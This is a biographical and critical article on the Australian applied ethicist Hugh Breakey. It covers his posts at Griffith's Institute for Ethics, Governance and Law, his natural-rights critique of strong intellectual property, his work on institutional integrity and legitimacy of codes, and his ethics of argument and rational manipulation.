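# Hugh Breakey: Career and Work in Applied Ethics, from Intellectual Property to Self-Driving Cars

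## Training, posts and professional roles

Hugh Breakey is an Australian moral and political philosopher. He is Principal Research Fellow and Deputy Director of the Institute for Ethics, Governance and Law (IEGL) at Griffith University in Brisbane. He was president of the Australian Association for Professional and Applied Ethics (AAPAE) from 2013 to 2026. His early research was on intellectual property. He then turned to institutions, the professions and the ethics of public argument. He began writing about artificial intelligence late, in two papers on self-driving cars that he co-wrote with colleagues.

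Most of this is applied ethics, the use of moral philosophy on practical questions in fields such as law, medicine, business and technology. These questions are narrower than what makes an action wrong in general or whether moral claims can be true. They usually concern what a particular person or organization may or must do, such as whether a doctor may override a patient's refusal or how much a mining company owes to the town beside its mine. Professional ethics is the study of the duties people have as members of a profession, and of the codes and bodies that support those duties. For example, a lawyer must keep a client's secrets in situations where a friend would be free to tell. A philosopher working on professional ethics studies what justifies the difference, and what sort of association or regulator would get lawyers to respect it.

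### Education and teaching

Before becoming a philosopher, Breakey had jobs as a construction worker, kitchenhand, pinball machine repairman and theatre director, according to a July 2021 Griffith University profile. His author page at Text Publishing, which publishes his fiction, adds editor, disc jockey and tennis-court builder. Neither source gives dates for these jobs.

Breakey became interested in philosophy through *Sophie's World*, a novel by the Norwegian writer Jostein Gaarder that tells the history of Western philosophy as a mystery story about a teenage girl. He told Griffith University that reading it was "the first time I was really exposed to genuine philosophical thought", and that it was extraordinary to find other people having the same weird thoughts and pursuing them with rigour. He also said his years outside universities gave him some humility and an awareness that behaving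 ethically at work and in ordinary life can be hard. These remarks come from the university's own publicity, so they are weak evidence about his philosophy, but they fit the subjects he went on to choose, many of which concern people trying to do a job properly.

Breakey completed a PhD in political philosophy and law at the University of Queensland in 2010. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, his thesis was about how natural rights limit the scope and strength of intellectual property, and it won a Dean's Award in 2011. (Natural rights are moral rights that people hold whether or not any law grants them.) He published articles in 2009 and 2010 in *The Modern Law Review* and *The Philosophical Quarterly*. His book on the thesis topic, *Intellectual Liberty*, came out in 2012.

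Breakey has held teaching jobs in philosophy and ethics at three universities in South-East Queensland: Bond, Queensland University of Technology and the University of Queensland. Healthed, an Australian company that runs courses for doctors, lists this teaching on his contributor page. At least some of it dates from the time of his doctorate, since his early PhilPeople entry already mentions it.

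### Posts at Griffith

Sources give different titles for Breakey's first post at Griffith. The early PhilPeople entry, whose latest date is the 2011 award, lists him as a Research Fellow at IEGL. The author note to his *Intellectual Liberty* (2012) lists him as a Postdoctoral Fellow at both IEGL and Griffith's Key Centre for Ethics, Law, Justice and Governance. Since a postdoctoral fellowship normally comes before a research fellowship, the two titles probably describe the same job, one of them loosely.

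According to the author note, his work in this role was a rights-based study of the international norms that protect civilians, part of a larger international project in association with the United Nations University. The study covered international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that states must shield their populations from atrocities and that other states have a responsibility to act when they fail. Breakey was working on war within about two years of his thesis on patents and copyright. His interest in rights continued, and the same note lists natural, human and legal rights among his research interests.

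He was still a Research Fellow at some point after becoming AAPAE president in 2013, since Integrity20's undated biography, *Hugh Breakey*, lists both roles together. By 9 September 2019 he was a Senior Research Fellow, according to the byline of an article on legitimacy listed on Griffith University's news page for him, *Hugh Breakey*. He had the same title in the July 2021 profile.

By April 2023 he was Deputy Director of the institute, according to the contributor notes in Breakey's *Social Licence and Ethical Practice*, a volume he edited. The institute's own undated page, Griffith University's *Making an internationally significant contribution in institutional and community governance*, lists him as Principal Research Fellow and Deputy Director. He was therefore promoted from senior to principal fellow some time after July 2021. Some biographies are out of date, including AAPAE's, which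 still calls him a Senior Research Fellow on a page that records the end of his presidency in 2026, but his employer is the more reliable source for his title.

According to AAPAE's *About Us* page, Breakey has more than fifty research publications and has worked on practical issues including peacekeeping, corruption and sustainable tourism. He also writes for general readers. The Griffith news page lists a March 2020 piece on what ordinary people owed each other as Australia went into lockdown and a June 2021 piece on the ethics of cancel culture.

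### The Institute for Ethics, Governance and Law

Breakey has spent nearly all of his academic career at one institute, IEGL, whose character helps to explain the range of his topics. The United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, initiated the institute. According to Griffith University's *Powerful partnerships that inspire global change*, setting it up made Griffith the first United Nations University Associated Institution in Australasia.

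The institute links Griffith with Queensland University of Technology and the Australian National University, and has partners in Manila (the Center for Asian Integrity), Delhi (OP Jindal University) and Nairobi (Strathmore University). Its headquarters were at the Key Centre from 2004 to 2014, which explains the double affiliation in the 2012 author note. It is now in the Griffith Law School, and a later PhilPeople profile of Breakey also places it within the university's Law Futures Centre.

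IEGL studies governance in a broad sense that includes professional bodies, corporations, corruption, climate policy and decisions to go to war. Its stated purpose is practical, and besides publishing research, its staff advise public agencies and run integrity training for policymakers in governments, international organisations and NGOs. Its funding comes from the Australian Research Council, multilateral bodies such as the World Bank, state, national and overseas governments, and NGOs such as the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Funders like these usually want a particular problem solved, so researchers who depend on them tend to move from problem to problem. Breakey's subjects look much like the institute's.

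Despite the institute's partnerships, its group at Griffith University is small. The university lists six people: Charles Sampford, the director; Breakey, the deputy director; three adjunct fellows; and a research assistant. Sampford and Breakey jointly supervise the institute's two current research students. One is writing on the moral importance of natural ocean beauty, particularly when people invoke it to oppose offshore wind farms. The other is writing on the use and misuse of contracts in multi-storey construction. Both topics are closely related to the institute's recent projects on offshore wind and the building industry.

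### The Australian Association for Professional and Applied Ethics

Breakey's main role outside the university has been in AAPAE, the national umbrella body for people who work on applied ethics. It grew out of a 1992 conference in Sydney on teaching the subject, where academics and professionals from different backgrounds wanted to keep meeting. They formed the association the following year. Its constitution commits it to networking, public discussion, the teaching of ethics, research into ways of strengthening ethical practice, and related conferences and publications. Membership is open in spirit to anyone who "wants or needs to think and talk about applied or professional ethics", as AAPAE puts it.

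The association endorses no particular viewpoint, so its president does not speak for a school of thought and its conference themes are not statements of an official position. An executive committee runs the association under its constitution, and a separate conference committee organises the annual meeting. AAPAE does not publicly set out distinct duties for the president. In practice, the president is the senior member of a working committee of academics, consultants and business people.

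Breakey was on that committee by 2012 and became president in 2013. AAPAE now lists him among its past presidents, with the dates 2013–2026, and names Jacqueline Boaks of Curtin University as president. He was not yet on the list of past presidents on 29 December 2025, and several biographies elsewhere still call him president. He remains on the executive committee. His tenure was unusually long, as no earlier president, going back to 1994, had served more than three years in a row.

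For those years, AAPAE's *Events* lists a student ethics olympiad in 2023, a symposium and special journal issue on artificial intelligence and the professions in 2024, and a 2025 conference titled *Ethical Futures for People and Planet*. The 2024 symposium shows that AI was on the association's agenda while Breakey was president, though it doesn't indicate his own views on AI.

The 28th annual meeting took place at Griffith on 11–13 August 2021, with support from the Law Futures Centre. Its theme was the "social licence to operate", which usually refers to the continuing acceptance of an organisation's activities by local people and other stakeholders. Breakey edited the resulting book, *Social Licence and Ethical Practice*, and wrote its opening chapter. It came out in April 2023 as volume 27 of the series Research in Ethical Issues in Organizations. The book also includes a study of moral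 settings in autonomous vehicles by Amir Rafiee, Yong Wu and Abdul Sattar, all of whom have Griffith connections. Breakey had earlier co-edited volume 24, *Educating for Ethical Survival*, with Charmayne Highfield and the series editors, Michael Schwartz and Howard Harris, both former AAPAE presidents.

The Blue Economy Cooperative Research Centre, part of an Australian Government programme for industry-led research, partly funded the 2023 book. Breakey (2023) acknowledges the grant in the opening chapter, *The Social Licence to Operate*. The funding is relevant to readers of his work on marine industries, though the chapter shows no sign of favouring industry and discusses, among other dangers, the risk that companies will use talk of a social licence as public relations.

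### Consulting and other work

Breakey has advised several Australian government bodies. AAPAE names three of them, and all three have to do with how professionals behave:

- the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services;
- the Financial Adviser Standards and Ethics Authority (FASEA), which set education and ethics standards for people who give financial advice;
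- the Professional Standards Councils, which approve and supervise schemes that cap the legal liability of a profession's members in return for commitments to raise standards and protect consumers.

Breakey's Griffith profile shows that he had consulted for several agencies by July 2021, but the dates of these engagements and the content of his advice are not publicly documented in the way his academic posts are. The list shows that regulators have wanted a philosopher's help with professional conduct, and that some of his knowledge of professional bodies comes from working for them. It is not enough evidence to credit him with any particular rule or code.

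He is also a Specialist Advisor at Principia Advisory, a private consulting firm that advises organisations on ethics, according to its page *Dr Hugh Breakey*. The page lists his areas of experience, including professional ethics, the social licence, climate change, safety industries and political deliberation.

Breakey is also a novelist. He told Griffith University that moral philosophy had influenced the themes of his first novel, *The Beautiful Fall*, and the kinds of situations its characters face. He also said that art can be a better way into philosophy for many readers than "a dry philosophical tract".

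## Natural rights and the limits of intellectual property, 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012, Breakey published a book and at least four articles on property, copyright and patents. In them he pursued the question behind his PhD thesis: if people have natural rights, what may an author or inventor forbid everyone else to do?

People usually defend copyright and patents as either good policy or a matter of justice. On the policy view, the law gives creators a temporary monopoly because the public gets more books and inventions in return. On the justice view, a person who makes something ought to own it, which seems to call for much stronger rights. The legal scholar James Boyle has asked why intellectual property should ever expire if its purpose isn't utilitarian. In *Natural Intellectual Property Rights and the Public Domain*, Breakey (2010) answers, "Because other people have rights too."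 He argues that no theory of natural rights, whether libertarian, left-libertarian or classical liberal, can justify strong intellectual property.

Most natural-rights writers in recent decades already wanted to limit intellectual property. Breakey thought they had failed to persuade lawyers and judges because they relied on disputed details of John Locke's theory, such as his rule against letting goods spoil. An opponent could always read Locke differently or drop the detail. Breakey therefore tried to base his argument on a few basic commitments, such as non-interference, fairness and self-ownership. Every natural rights theory accepts at least some of them.

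### Locke on labour and property

Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, but that each person owned their own body and labour. Someone who gathers wild apples mixes labour with them, and the apples become that person's property. Locke added the condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, that the gatherer must leave "enough and as good" for others. A demanding reading of the proviso requires that latecomers still have a similar chance to acquire things, while a weaker reading requires only that they be no worse off than before anyone owned anything.

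The case for owning ideas can look even stronger than the case for owning land. A farmer needs soil that nobody made, and so has to take something out of the common stock, but a novelist seems to take nothing. The novel would not exist without the novelist's work, and everything that was there before is still there for others to use. On this argument, the novelist should own the novel completely and permanently, and decide who may use it and how.

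Breakey thinks the comparison between land and ideas fails early on. Two people can't grow different crops on the same plot, so a farmer who can't exclude others can't farm. But a reader who thinks about a novel, criticises it or borrows its general approach doesn't stop the novelist from writing and selling it. Breakey accepts that large-scale copying and selling plausibly interferes with the novelist's project and, more hesitantly, says the same of translations and abridgements. If property is justified because it protects people's projects from interference, that justification supports much narrower rights over ideas than over land.

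### How one person can bind everyone else

Theories like Locke's also have to explain how a settler who claims a field can impose a duty on everyone else to keep off it without their consent. Bas van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, traces this worry to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who thought that natural equality made the consent of others necessary. Immanuel Kant held that only a state, which unites everyone's will in law, could make such a claim rightful. More recently, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron called the one-sided imposition of duties "radically unfamiliar".

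In *Without Consent*, Breakey (2009) replies that people regularly impose duties on each other in this way. Van der Vossen credits him and the philosopher A. John Simmons with several examples. Someone who picks up an object gives others a duty not to snatch it, and someone who takes shelter gives others a duty not to disturb them. Since such powers are ordinary, Breakey says, philosophers should ask which of them are reasonable, and he offers criteria for deciding. He uses two of these tests in his work on intellectual property. A power to impose duties is suspect if using it denies others the chance to do the same or leaves them worse off.

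Van der Vossen finds the move from everyday examples to property "too quick". Nobody can oblige a stranger to read their papers or meet them for coffee, so many one-sided impositions are unacceptable. He also thinks the everyday examples only apply or revive duties people already had. If a man with a shaved head grows his hair, others must not touch it, but only because they already had a duty not to touch him without permission.

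This is partly unfair to Breakey, whose criteria try to separate acceptable impositions from worrying ones. Van der Vossen's stronger point is that the worry is about authority, not how much is left for others. Neither leaving enough and as good nor giving everyone the same power explains why one person's decision can bind another. Breakey's two tests are open to this objection. But it does not help defenders of strong intellectual property, who have to explain an even wider power, since publishing a poem would bind the whole world and fencing a field binds only the neighbours.

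### Five limits on ownership

To say what counts as "strong" intellectual property, Breakey picks out five limits in existing law. Together they sustain a robust public domain, meaning a large stock of ideas that almost anyone can reach, discuss and build on. The first two restrict the scope of the owner's right, the next two its strength, and the last its duration:

- **Ideas themselves have no owner.** Copyright and patents give a monopoly over certain kinds of copying. They do not let an author forbid people to know what is in a published book.
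- **The monopoly covers only some ideas.** Copyright protects specific characters, events and wording, but not general themes, genres or methods. Patents require an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. Recipes, dances, fashions and practical techniques usually go unprotected.
- **Fair use** allows copying for purposes such as teaching, journalism, criticism and satire. Some patent laws similarly let researchers experiment on an invention without paying.
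- **First sale** lets the buyer of a book lend it or sell it on, which makes libraries and second-hand bookshops possible.
- **Expiry** ends the owner's monopoly after a fixed time.

Breakey uses American names for several of these limits, but he notes that other countries achieve similar results in other ways. He calls a proposed natural right "strong" if it would systematically weaken one or more of the limits. A small breach is not enough to make a right strong. For example, some European countries give artists a share in later sales of their work, which conflicts with first sale, but these countries still have a robust public domain.

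### Constraints from inside the theory of property

In his book, Breakey distinguishes internal constraints on intellectual property, which come from the reasons for recognising property at all, from external constraints, which come from other rights, above all the right to intellectual liberty. The 2010 article deals mainly with internal constraints, and Breakey says in a footnote that he is making no claim there about a separate right that limits intellectual property from outside.

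Consistency is one internal constraint. Every creator relies on language, concepts and techniques that earlier people developed. If creators own their ideas forever, those earlier people did too, and everyone alive owes them or their heirs. Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American libertarian, accepted that past inventors had the same perpetual rights, but denied that the dead keep any property in what they leave behind. Breakey objects that Spooner avoids this universal debt only by dropping his principle when it becomes inconvenient.

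Adam Moore, a contemporary defender of strong intellectual property rights, suggests that people may already have paid for inherited ideas through their education, or that earlier creators shared them freely. Breakey answers that paying a teacher does not show that the teacher owned the ideas. He adds that copyright and patents could not exist if making an idea public counted as giving it away.

Breakey thinks the consistency argument is decisive only against perpetual rights. If rights expire, a determined libertarian could accept the extra bureaucracy and the harm to science for the sake of justice.

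Breakey has more success with a principle he calls robust universalisability, which generalises the demanding reading of Locke's proviso: people who want others to respect the results of some activity must not, by doing it, take away others' opportunity to do the same. Moore and Spooner would let independent inventors of the same thing share the rights to it. But once the first inventor has advertised the invention, nobody who saw the advertisement can invent it independently, just as nobody can solve a riddle after hearing the answer.

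Moore replies that there are infinitely many other ideas to discover. Breakey responds that useful ideas build on earlier ones, so an inventor who may not use the wheel or the lever does not have a comparable chance of inventing something valuable. The chance to reinvent something is also worth less, in money and recognition, than the chance to invent it. The five limits address this problem by letting later inventors use the old idea to discover something else, although they lose the chance to discover the old idea itself.

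Many libertarians reject the demanding reading of the proviso, at least for land, so Breakey argues from premises they accept. One argument concerns how they justify owning land. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, held that people born too late to claim land have no complaint if they can make a living at least as well as they could have without private property. Breakey points out that these latecomers can do so largely because they have access to useful knowledge. The justification for owning land therefore weakens as other people control more of that knowledge.

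Breakey also argues that people should owe nothing for ideas that reach them on their own land, just as a neighbour owes nothing when a landowner drains a swamp and happens to improve the land nearby. He criticises how the Canadian courts handled a dispute between the seed company Monsanto and a farmer named Schmeiser, whose crop had become contaminated with patented genetically modified seed, probably from a neighbouring plot. The courts found that Schmeiser had infringed the patent by replanting the seed, although he disputed having cultivated it deliberately. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a farmer's knowledge of the seed was relevant and ordered no remedy, but Breakey thinks it gave too little weight to the farmer's property rights.

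His argument from self-ownership is similar. A fence keeps people off one field but leaves them free to dance or speak anywhere else, whereas a right over a dance restricts what they may do with their bodies wherever they are.

Breakey then argues that no future theory of natural rights could justify strong intellectual property. Philosophers mostly explain rights as protecting either important interests or choice. If rights protect interests, one person's use of a right should not destroy other people's similar opportunities. If they protect choice, each person needs an area of control, beginning with their own body. Breakey argues that strong intellectual property violates both requirements, and compares it to a first settler's claim to have founded a state religion that all later arrivals must respect. His argument assumes that these are the only two viable explanations of rights, so a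 philosopher who rejected both could still avoid its conclusion.

### The right to intellectual liberty

The main external constraint in Breakey's book is intellectual liberty, by which he means a right to find things out and to use that knowledge in deciding how to act. He devotes one chapter to its ethical justification and another to its place in the law.

Some legal theorists doubt that people's freedom to use ideas amounts to a right. They draw on Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who distinguished a claim, which puts a duty on someone else, from a liberty, which is only the absence of a duty. On this view, a reader who may quote a book only lacks a duty not to quote it. In a dispute, an author with a right seems to have a stronger case than a reader with a mere permission. Breakey (2010), in *User's Rights and the Public Domain*, argues that these critics are mistaken even on their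 own theories of rights. He also had some legal precedent. In a 2004 case about copying at a law library, the Supreme Court of Canada treated users' rights as no less central to copyright than authors' rights, according to *Taking User Rights Seriously*, a paper on the ruling.

Intellectual liberty most directly affects the scope of intellectual property, because an owner who could stop people from learning facts or methods would violate the right itself. It also limits the strength of intellectual property by protecting research, criticism and discussion. Because the right includes acting on one's knowledge, the duration of a patent matters more than that of a copyright. A patent stops people from acting on something they already know, whereas they can learn from a copyrighted book and act on what it teaches. The right is not absolute, however, and Breakey concludes that the law needs a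 balance between creators and users.

In an illustrative example that is not Breakey's own, a farmer buys a copyrighted manual that describes a new way of rotating crops to control pests. The author may forbid her to print and sell copies, and perhaps to publish a translation, but may not forbid her to use the method on her farm or teach it to a neighbour in her own words. She may also quote the manual in a critical review and sell her copy second-hand. After the copyright expires, anyone may reprint the manual.

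Part of this would change if the method needed a patented seed drill. The farmer could learn from the public patent exactly how the drill works, and in some countries she could build one to test the design. But she could not build one for ordinary use without permission until the patent expired. The inventor could instead have kept the drill secret, since Breakey accepts that people may withhold their ideas and that nobody has a general right to demand access to them.

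### Objections and reception

Breakey's case is strong against Spooner and Moore, because both want rights that would remove several of the five limits. It is weaker against people who want a modest extension of current law. Breakey says in his abstract that no natural rights theory coherently supports strengthening existing rights. But the article defends the general shape of the limits, and he says explicitly that he is not defending their present levels. A copyright extended by ten years would still expire. His arguments give some reason to oppose the extension, but they do not show that every natural rights theorist must oppose it.

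The arguments about land and self-ownership, by contrast, seem to prove too much. If nobody may restrict what people do with their own printers and paper, even a short copyright looks unjust. Stephan Kinsella (2009), a libertarian who practised patent law, accepts that conclusion and rejects intellectual property altogether. Breakey does not go that far, but he admits that libertarians have reason to be wary of even limited rights.

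Breakey had already offered a different basis for such rights in *Liberalism and intellectual property rights* (2009). He begins with people who have little more than the right to use their own ideas and to make contracts. Creators could then share their work on agreed terms, and he argues that in some circumstances institutions like copyright and patents might best protect these voluntary dealings. This argument supports only a minimal system. Breakey also has to explain why the terms should bind people who never signed a contract, such as someone who finds a discarded book and wants to print copies.

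People who justify intellectual property only by its incentives can agree with much of this and still want stronger rights, if those would produce more creative work. Breakey deliberately sets aside arguments from utility in the 2010 article. Graeme Austin, in *Property on the Line*, his inaugural lecture at Victoria University of Wellington in November 2012, argued that copyright's incentives often add to the material available to later creators. If so, copyright and the public domain are less opposed than they look. Whether a particular extension of copyright has this effect is an empirical question that a theory of natural rights cannot settle. Intellectual liberty would still matter, because a larger stock of books is of limited use to people who may not build on what they read.

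The *Law and Politics Book Review* called Breakey's book "a valuable new component" in the theory of intellectual property law. Its reviewer thought Breakey's vocabulary for describing freedoms would be useful in other fields too. Lionel Bently, a specialist in intellectual property law at Cambridge, predicted in an endorsement that the book would become a key reference point. Both comments come from the publisher's page, which naturally features praise. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists six works that cite the 2010 article, including a 2015 paper on left-libertarianism and a 2018 paper on intellectual property and practical reason. This count suggests a modest influence among philosophers, though the archive probably misses many citations in law journals.

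## Institutions, professions and the ethics of argument, 2012 to 2026

After *Intellectual Liberty*, Breakey turned from property to two other subjects. He worked with colleagues at IEGL on how institutions and professions can live up to what they promise, and mostly alone on what people owe each other when they argue.

Breakey's work on institutions started with war, the subject of his first post at Griffith. IEGL produced a guide for policymakers and practitioners that compares the Responsibility to Protect with the protection of civilians, a principle that peacekeepers and others follow in armed conflicts. According to Griffith University's *Institute for Ethics, Governance and Law research*, the guide covers the norms, institutions and operations behind each principle, and when both apply to the same organisation. Peacekeepers in a civil war may have to protect villagers from ordinary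 fighting every day, whereas the Responsibility to Protect applies only to atrocities, in peacetime as well as in war. An official who confuses the two may make routine protection look like a step towards military intervention.

### Institutional integrity

People often use "integrity" to mean honesty or freedom from corruption. Breakey, Cadman and Sampford (2015), in *Conceptualizing Personal and Institutional Integrity*, start from the wider idea of living up to the values one claims to hold. They apply it to both people and institutions, and distinguish three kinds:

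- **Consistency-integrity:** the agent's actions match its claimed values.
- **Coherence-integrity:** the agent's character or internal make-up matches those values.
- **Context-integrity:** the agent's surroundings help it to live up to them.

Suppose a hospital (not their own example) says that patients come first. It has consistency-integrity if it puts patients first when it treats them. It lacks coherence-integrity if it pays managers a bonus for every early discharge, and it lacks context-integrity if it loses funding for taking difficult cases. A nurse there might care about patients and look after them well, yet lack context-integrity because the ward has too few staff for her to keep doing so.

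These failures need different remedies. Sacking a manager who discharges patients too early will do little good if the bonus scheme stays in place, since the next manager will face the same temptation.

An institution's integrity is judged against its "public institutional justification", the values and goals it publicly proclaims. An institution has comprehensive-integrity when its activities, ethics, internal organisation and external relations all fit this justification. Coherence-integrity and context-integrity together make up its integrity system, the arrangements inside and outside the institution that hold it to those values and goals.

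Measuring institutions against their own claims favours those that promise little. A charity that promises to end homelessness will fall short, while a company that promises only to obey the law and pay dividends may pass easily. Requiring the justification to be public helps a little, because few institutions could openly say that they exist to enrich their managers. But an institution can still live up to values that are too modest or wrong, so integrity in this sense doesn't guarantee that it acts justly.

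Breakey and his colleagues applied the framework to the international climate regime, meaning the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and the agreements and bodies around it. The convention recognises that countries have "common but differentiated" responsibilities. The Kyoto Protocol put this into practice by giving one group of countries legally binding duties to limit emissions and another group none. Negotiators then argued bitterly over whether the regime planned for 2020 should keep such a division.

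Applying the integrity framework means checking whether the regime's rules fit the principle it has publicly adopted. This would count against a treaty that ignored differences between rich and poor countries altogether. It helps less in the actual dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the principle required. The framework seems more useful for finding obstacles outside the regime. One chapter of *Ethical Values and the Integrity of the Climate Change Regime* examines the World Trade Organization as part of the regime's context, since trade rules may limit what countries can do about carbon-heavy imports. A second volume, *Governing the Climate Change Regime* (Cadman, Maguire and Sampford, 2016), includes a chapter by Breakey, Cadman and Sampford on governance values.

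### Codes of ethics and strata managers

Professions usually state their values in a code of ethics. If members obey the code only to avoid a penalty, it will do little when nobody is watching. In *Harnessing multidimensional legitimacy for codes of ethics*, Breakey (2021) looks at how a code can gain moral authority over the people it binds.

He answers that legitimacy has several independent sources. Australia's Professional Standards Councils, one of the bodies he has advised, summarise the paper in their research library. They report that Breakey identifies ten sources and applies them to six stages in developing and implementing a code. A code can gain or lose legitimacy at any stage. For instance, a professional body might consult its members carefully while drafting a code, then lose their respect by enforcing it only against junior members.

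The Councils' summary concerns whether practitioners *see* a code as morally authoritative. In a short article for Griffith, Breakey defines legitimacy differently, as the qualities that actually give people good moral reasons to respect and support an institution. He had used this sense in 2018 articles on copyright law and human rights. A code can have the first kind of legitimacy without the second, as when a profession happily accepts a code that protects its members from complaints. A good code needs both, because members will ignore a code they despise, and clients gain nothing from a popular code that fails to protect them.

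Breakey (2022), in *The Comprehensive Multidimensional Legitimacy Model*, says that some factors can act as "defeaters", so that a serious failure on a pivotal dimension outweighs support from all the others. The sources therefore cannot simply be added up. A code that told members of a profession to hide each other's dangerous mistakes would plausibly have no authority, however fairly it was drafted. Which dimensions are pivotal depends on the context, so applying the model still takes a good deal of judgement.

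Strata managers are a good test of these ideas. Owners in an Australian apartment block share responsibility for common property such as the roof and stairs, and they often hire a strata manager to collect fees and arrange repairs and insurance. In September 2024, Breakey, Sampford and the housing researcher Hazel Easthope wrote in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers, that many of these managers have conflicts of interest. Insurance commissions are a well-known source. A manager who earns a commission on the building's policy may be paid most for one that isn't the best for the owners, who rarely know what the insurance should cost.

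In the integrity framework's terms, an honest manager may still work for a firm that depends on commissions, in a market where owners choose the firm with the lowest advertised fee. Telling managers to be more honest would achieve little. A code could require them to disclose commissions, which they would probably accept, but the incentive would remain. A ban would remove the incentive, but managers who rely on commissions might see it as an attack on their livelihood. They would be more likely to respect a ban if they had helped to write it and it included a realistic way to charge higher fees.

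Sampford leads a larger IEGL project, funded by the Australian Research Council, on trust in residential construction. It examines whether stronger professions could raise building standards. Breakey has also worked on the "blue economy" (industries that use the ocean). He co-wrote a 2023 review of scholarship on the ethics of fish farming and a 2024 paper on making ocean governance more equitable.

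### The ethics of arguing

In *Of argument and ethics*, an early piece for AAPAE members, Breakey suggested that the norms of good argument and of ethics both involve taking other people seriously. He developed the idea in an article about six years later.

Most people agree that arguers should listen, describe opposing views fairly and give relevant reasons. Philosophers have usually defended these norms because they help people reach the truth. In *The ethics of arguing*, Breakey (2019) argues that breaking them is also morally wrong in many cases, because the benefits of good argument are themselves morally important and arguers owe each other respect as rational people.

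He also relies on the ethics of joint action. Two people who argue in good faith act together by agreeing on terms, finding common ground and testing each other's reasons. Each is open to changing their mind and expects the same of the other. In *The Ethics of Argument*, his plain-language account of the article, Breakey (2019) says that a person who ignores the rules can frustrate the other's search for understanding, and that a person who wins by bamboozling the other may be guilty of manipulation or intimidation. Good argument also helps groups make decisions without forcing anyone to agree.

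People are bad judges of whether others are arguing well. Breakey notes that a challenge to someone's beliefs can threaten their self-image, their social standing and their loyalty to a group. They then tend to retaliate and to think the other person is being illogical. This creates a problem for his own theory, because if breaking the norms of argument is a moral failing, angry people can also accuse each other of that. He advises people to be slow to judge an opponent's standards and to help the opponent clarify their reasoning instead, which makes the norms mainly a guide to one's own conduct.

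### Calling an argument harmful or offensive

In his next article on the subject, *That's Unhelpful, Harmful and Offensive!*, Breakey (2020) directly addresses this kind of accusation, which he calls a meta-argument allegation. It is a complaint that an argument is wrongfully offensive or will have bad social consequences, whether or not the argument is sound. If someone cites a crime statistic in a debate about immigration, a critic might make the ordinary objection that the figure is out of date. A critic who instead replies that quoting the figure will encourage attacks on migrants is making a meta-argument allegation, which could be true even if the figure is correct.

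Breakey accepts that such complaints are sometimes right, but he worries about what they do to a discussion. An accusation of wrongdoing seems urgent, so people drop the original subject to deal with it. The accusation is usually as debatable as the argument it interrupted, because people disagree about how much a predicted harm matters and who is to blame if a third party reacts violently. The accused often respond with accusations of their own. People who find an argument offensive also have an excuse for not thinking about it. Breakey therefore defends "argumentational tolerance", a principled wariness about making these allegations.

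This wariness may harm some people more than others. Stevens (2022), in *Silence at the meta-level*, points out that arguers often need to discuss the rules of their argument precisely when one of them has more power, and that the weaker person may find it too risky to raise them. A junior employee who finds a manager's remarks degrading already has good reason to keep quiet, and has another if the workplace expects everyone to be wary of complaining about offensive arguments. Breakey's advice works better for people with a large audience behind them, whose accusations can end a discussion or somebody's job.

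### Rational manipulation

Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) argues that a person can manipulate someone while giving them only true premises and good reasons.

In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she leaves them out. This is rational manipulation if Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something she sincerely thinks is true and justified, and if Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold such facts back.

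The last condition excludes many familiar cases. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, and jurors know that courts keep certain evidence from them. A speaker who runs out of time or concentrates on the strongest points does not manipulate anyone either. Doctors are a harder case because a patient may expect a doctor to stick to the medical science, but may also expect to hear anything that matters to the decision, since doctors have a duty to obtain informed consent.

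Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, and probably would not have agreed to one in which Anna secretly chose what he could know. She bypasses his ability to reason, when she could have told him the facts and explained why she thinks they are irrelevant. And she interferes with his control over his own life, which includes deciding what to learn. Here Breakey draws on his earlier work on intellectual liberty.

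The main objection is that true beliefs matter, sometimes a great deal. The philosopher Stephen John makes this case for science communication. He argues that most people have an idealised picture of science and do not realise that respectable scientists can be dogmatic or leave out some data. When they learn about such practices, they wrongly start to doubt well-supported findings, as happened in the "climategate" controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails. John concludes that experts should sometimes conceal how science works, because they owe the public whatever will best serve its interest in knowing the truth.

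Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. Lawyers also keep secrets, but everybody knows that they do, and laws and professional bodies regulate it. Scientists who followed John's advice would have to keep the policy itself secret. Breakey also doubts that manipulators can reliably judge when to manipulate, since people tend to overestimate their own rationality. If people later discover the hidden evidence, they may abandon the belief that depended on its absence and stop trusting the person who hid it.

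Breakey allows that manipulation might be justified in rare, urgent cases where the stakes are very high, but does not say how high. A defender of John could answer that climate change easily qualifies. Breakey's practical arguments are stronger here than his argument from respect. Climate scientists need the public's trust for decades, and thousands of people would have to keep the manipulation secret.

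### Public essays on speech

Breakey has also written about free speech for general readers, often on the Australian website Open Forum. His book reviews there include Jonathan Haidt's on smartphones and young people, Yascha Mounk's on identity politics and A.C. Grayling's on the culture wars. Most of what he criticises is on the left, though in a January 2021 essay he treated conspiracy theories on the right as contributing equally to the threat to liberal democracy.

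His essays on cancel culture respond to an open letter in *Harper's Magazine* in July 2020, in which 150 writers and academics complained of growing intolerance towards opposing views. In the version that Griffith University published, Breakey says that it may be right to call a remark racist or to stop supporting the person who made it. He objects to harsher responses such as threats, continued hounding, publishing someone's private details or demanding that they lose their job. These can be out of proportion to the offence, and a crowd has no clear rules or fair procedure for deciding guilt. Shaming can also make people hold their views more firmly. If a large part of the political spectrum can no longer speak, democratic decisions lose some of their legitimacy.

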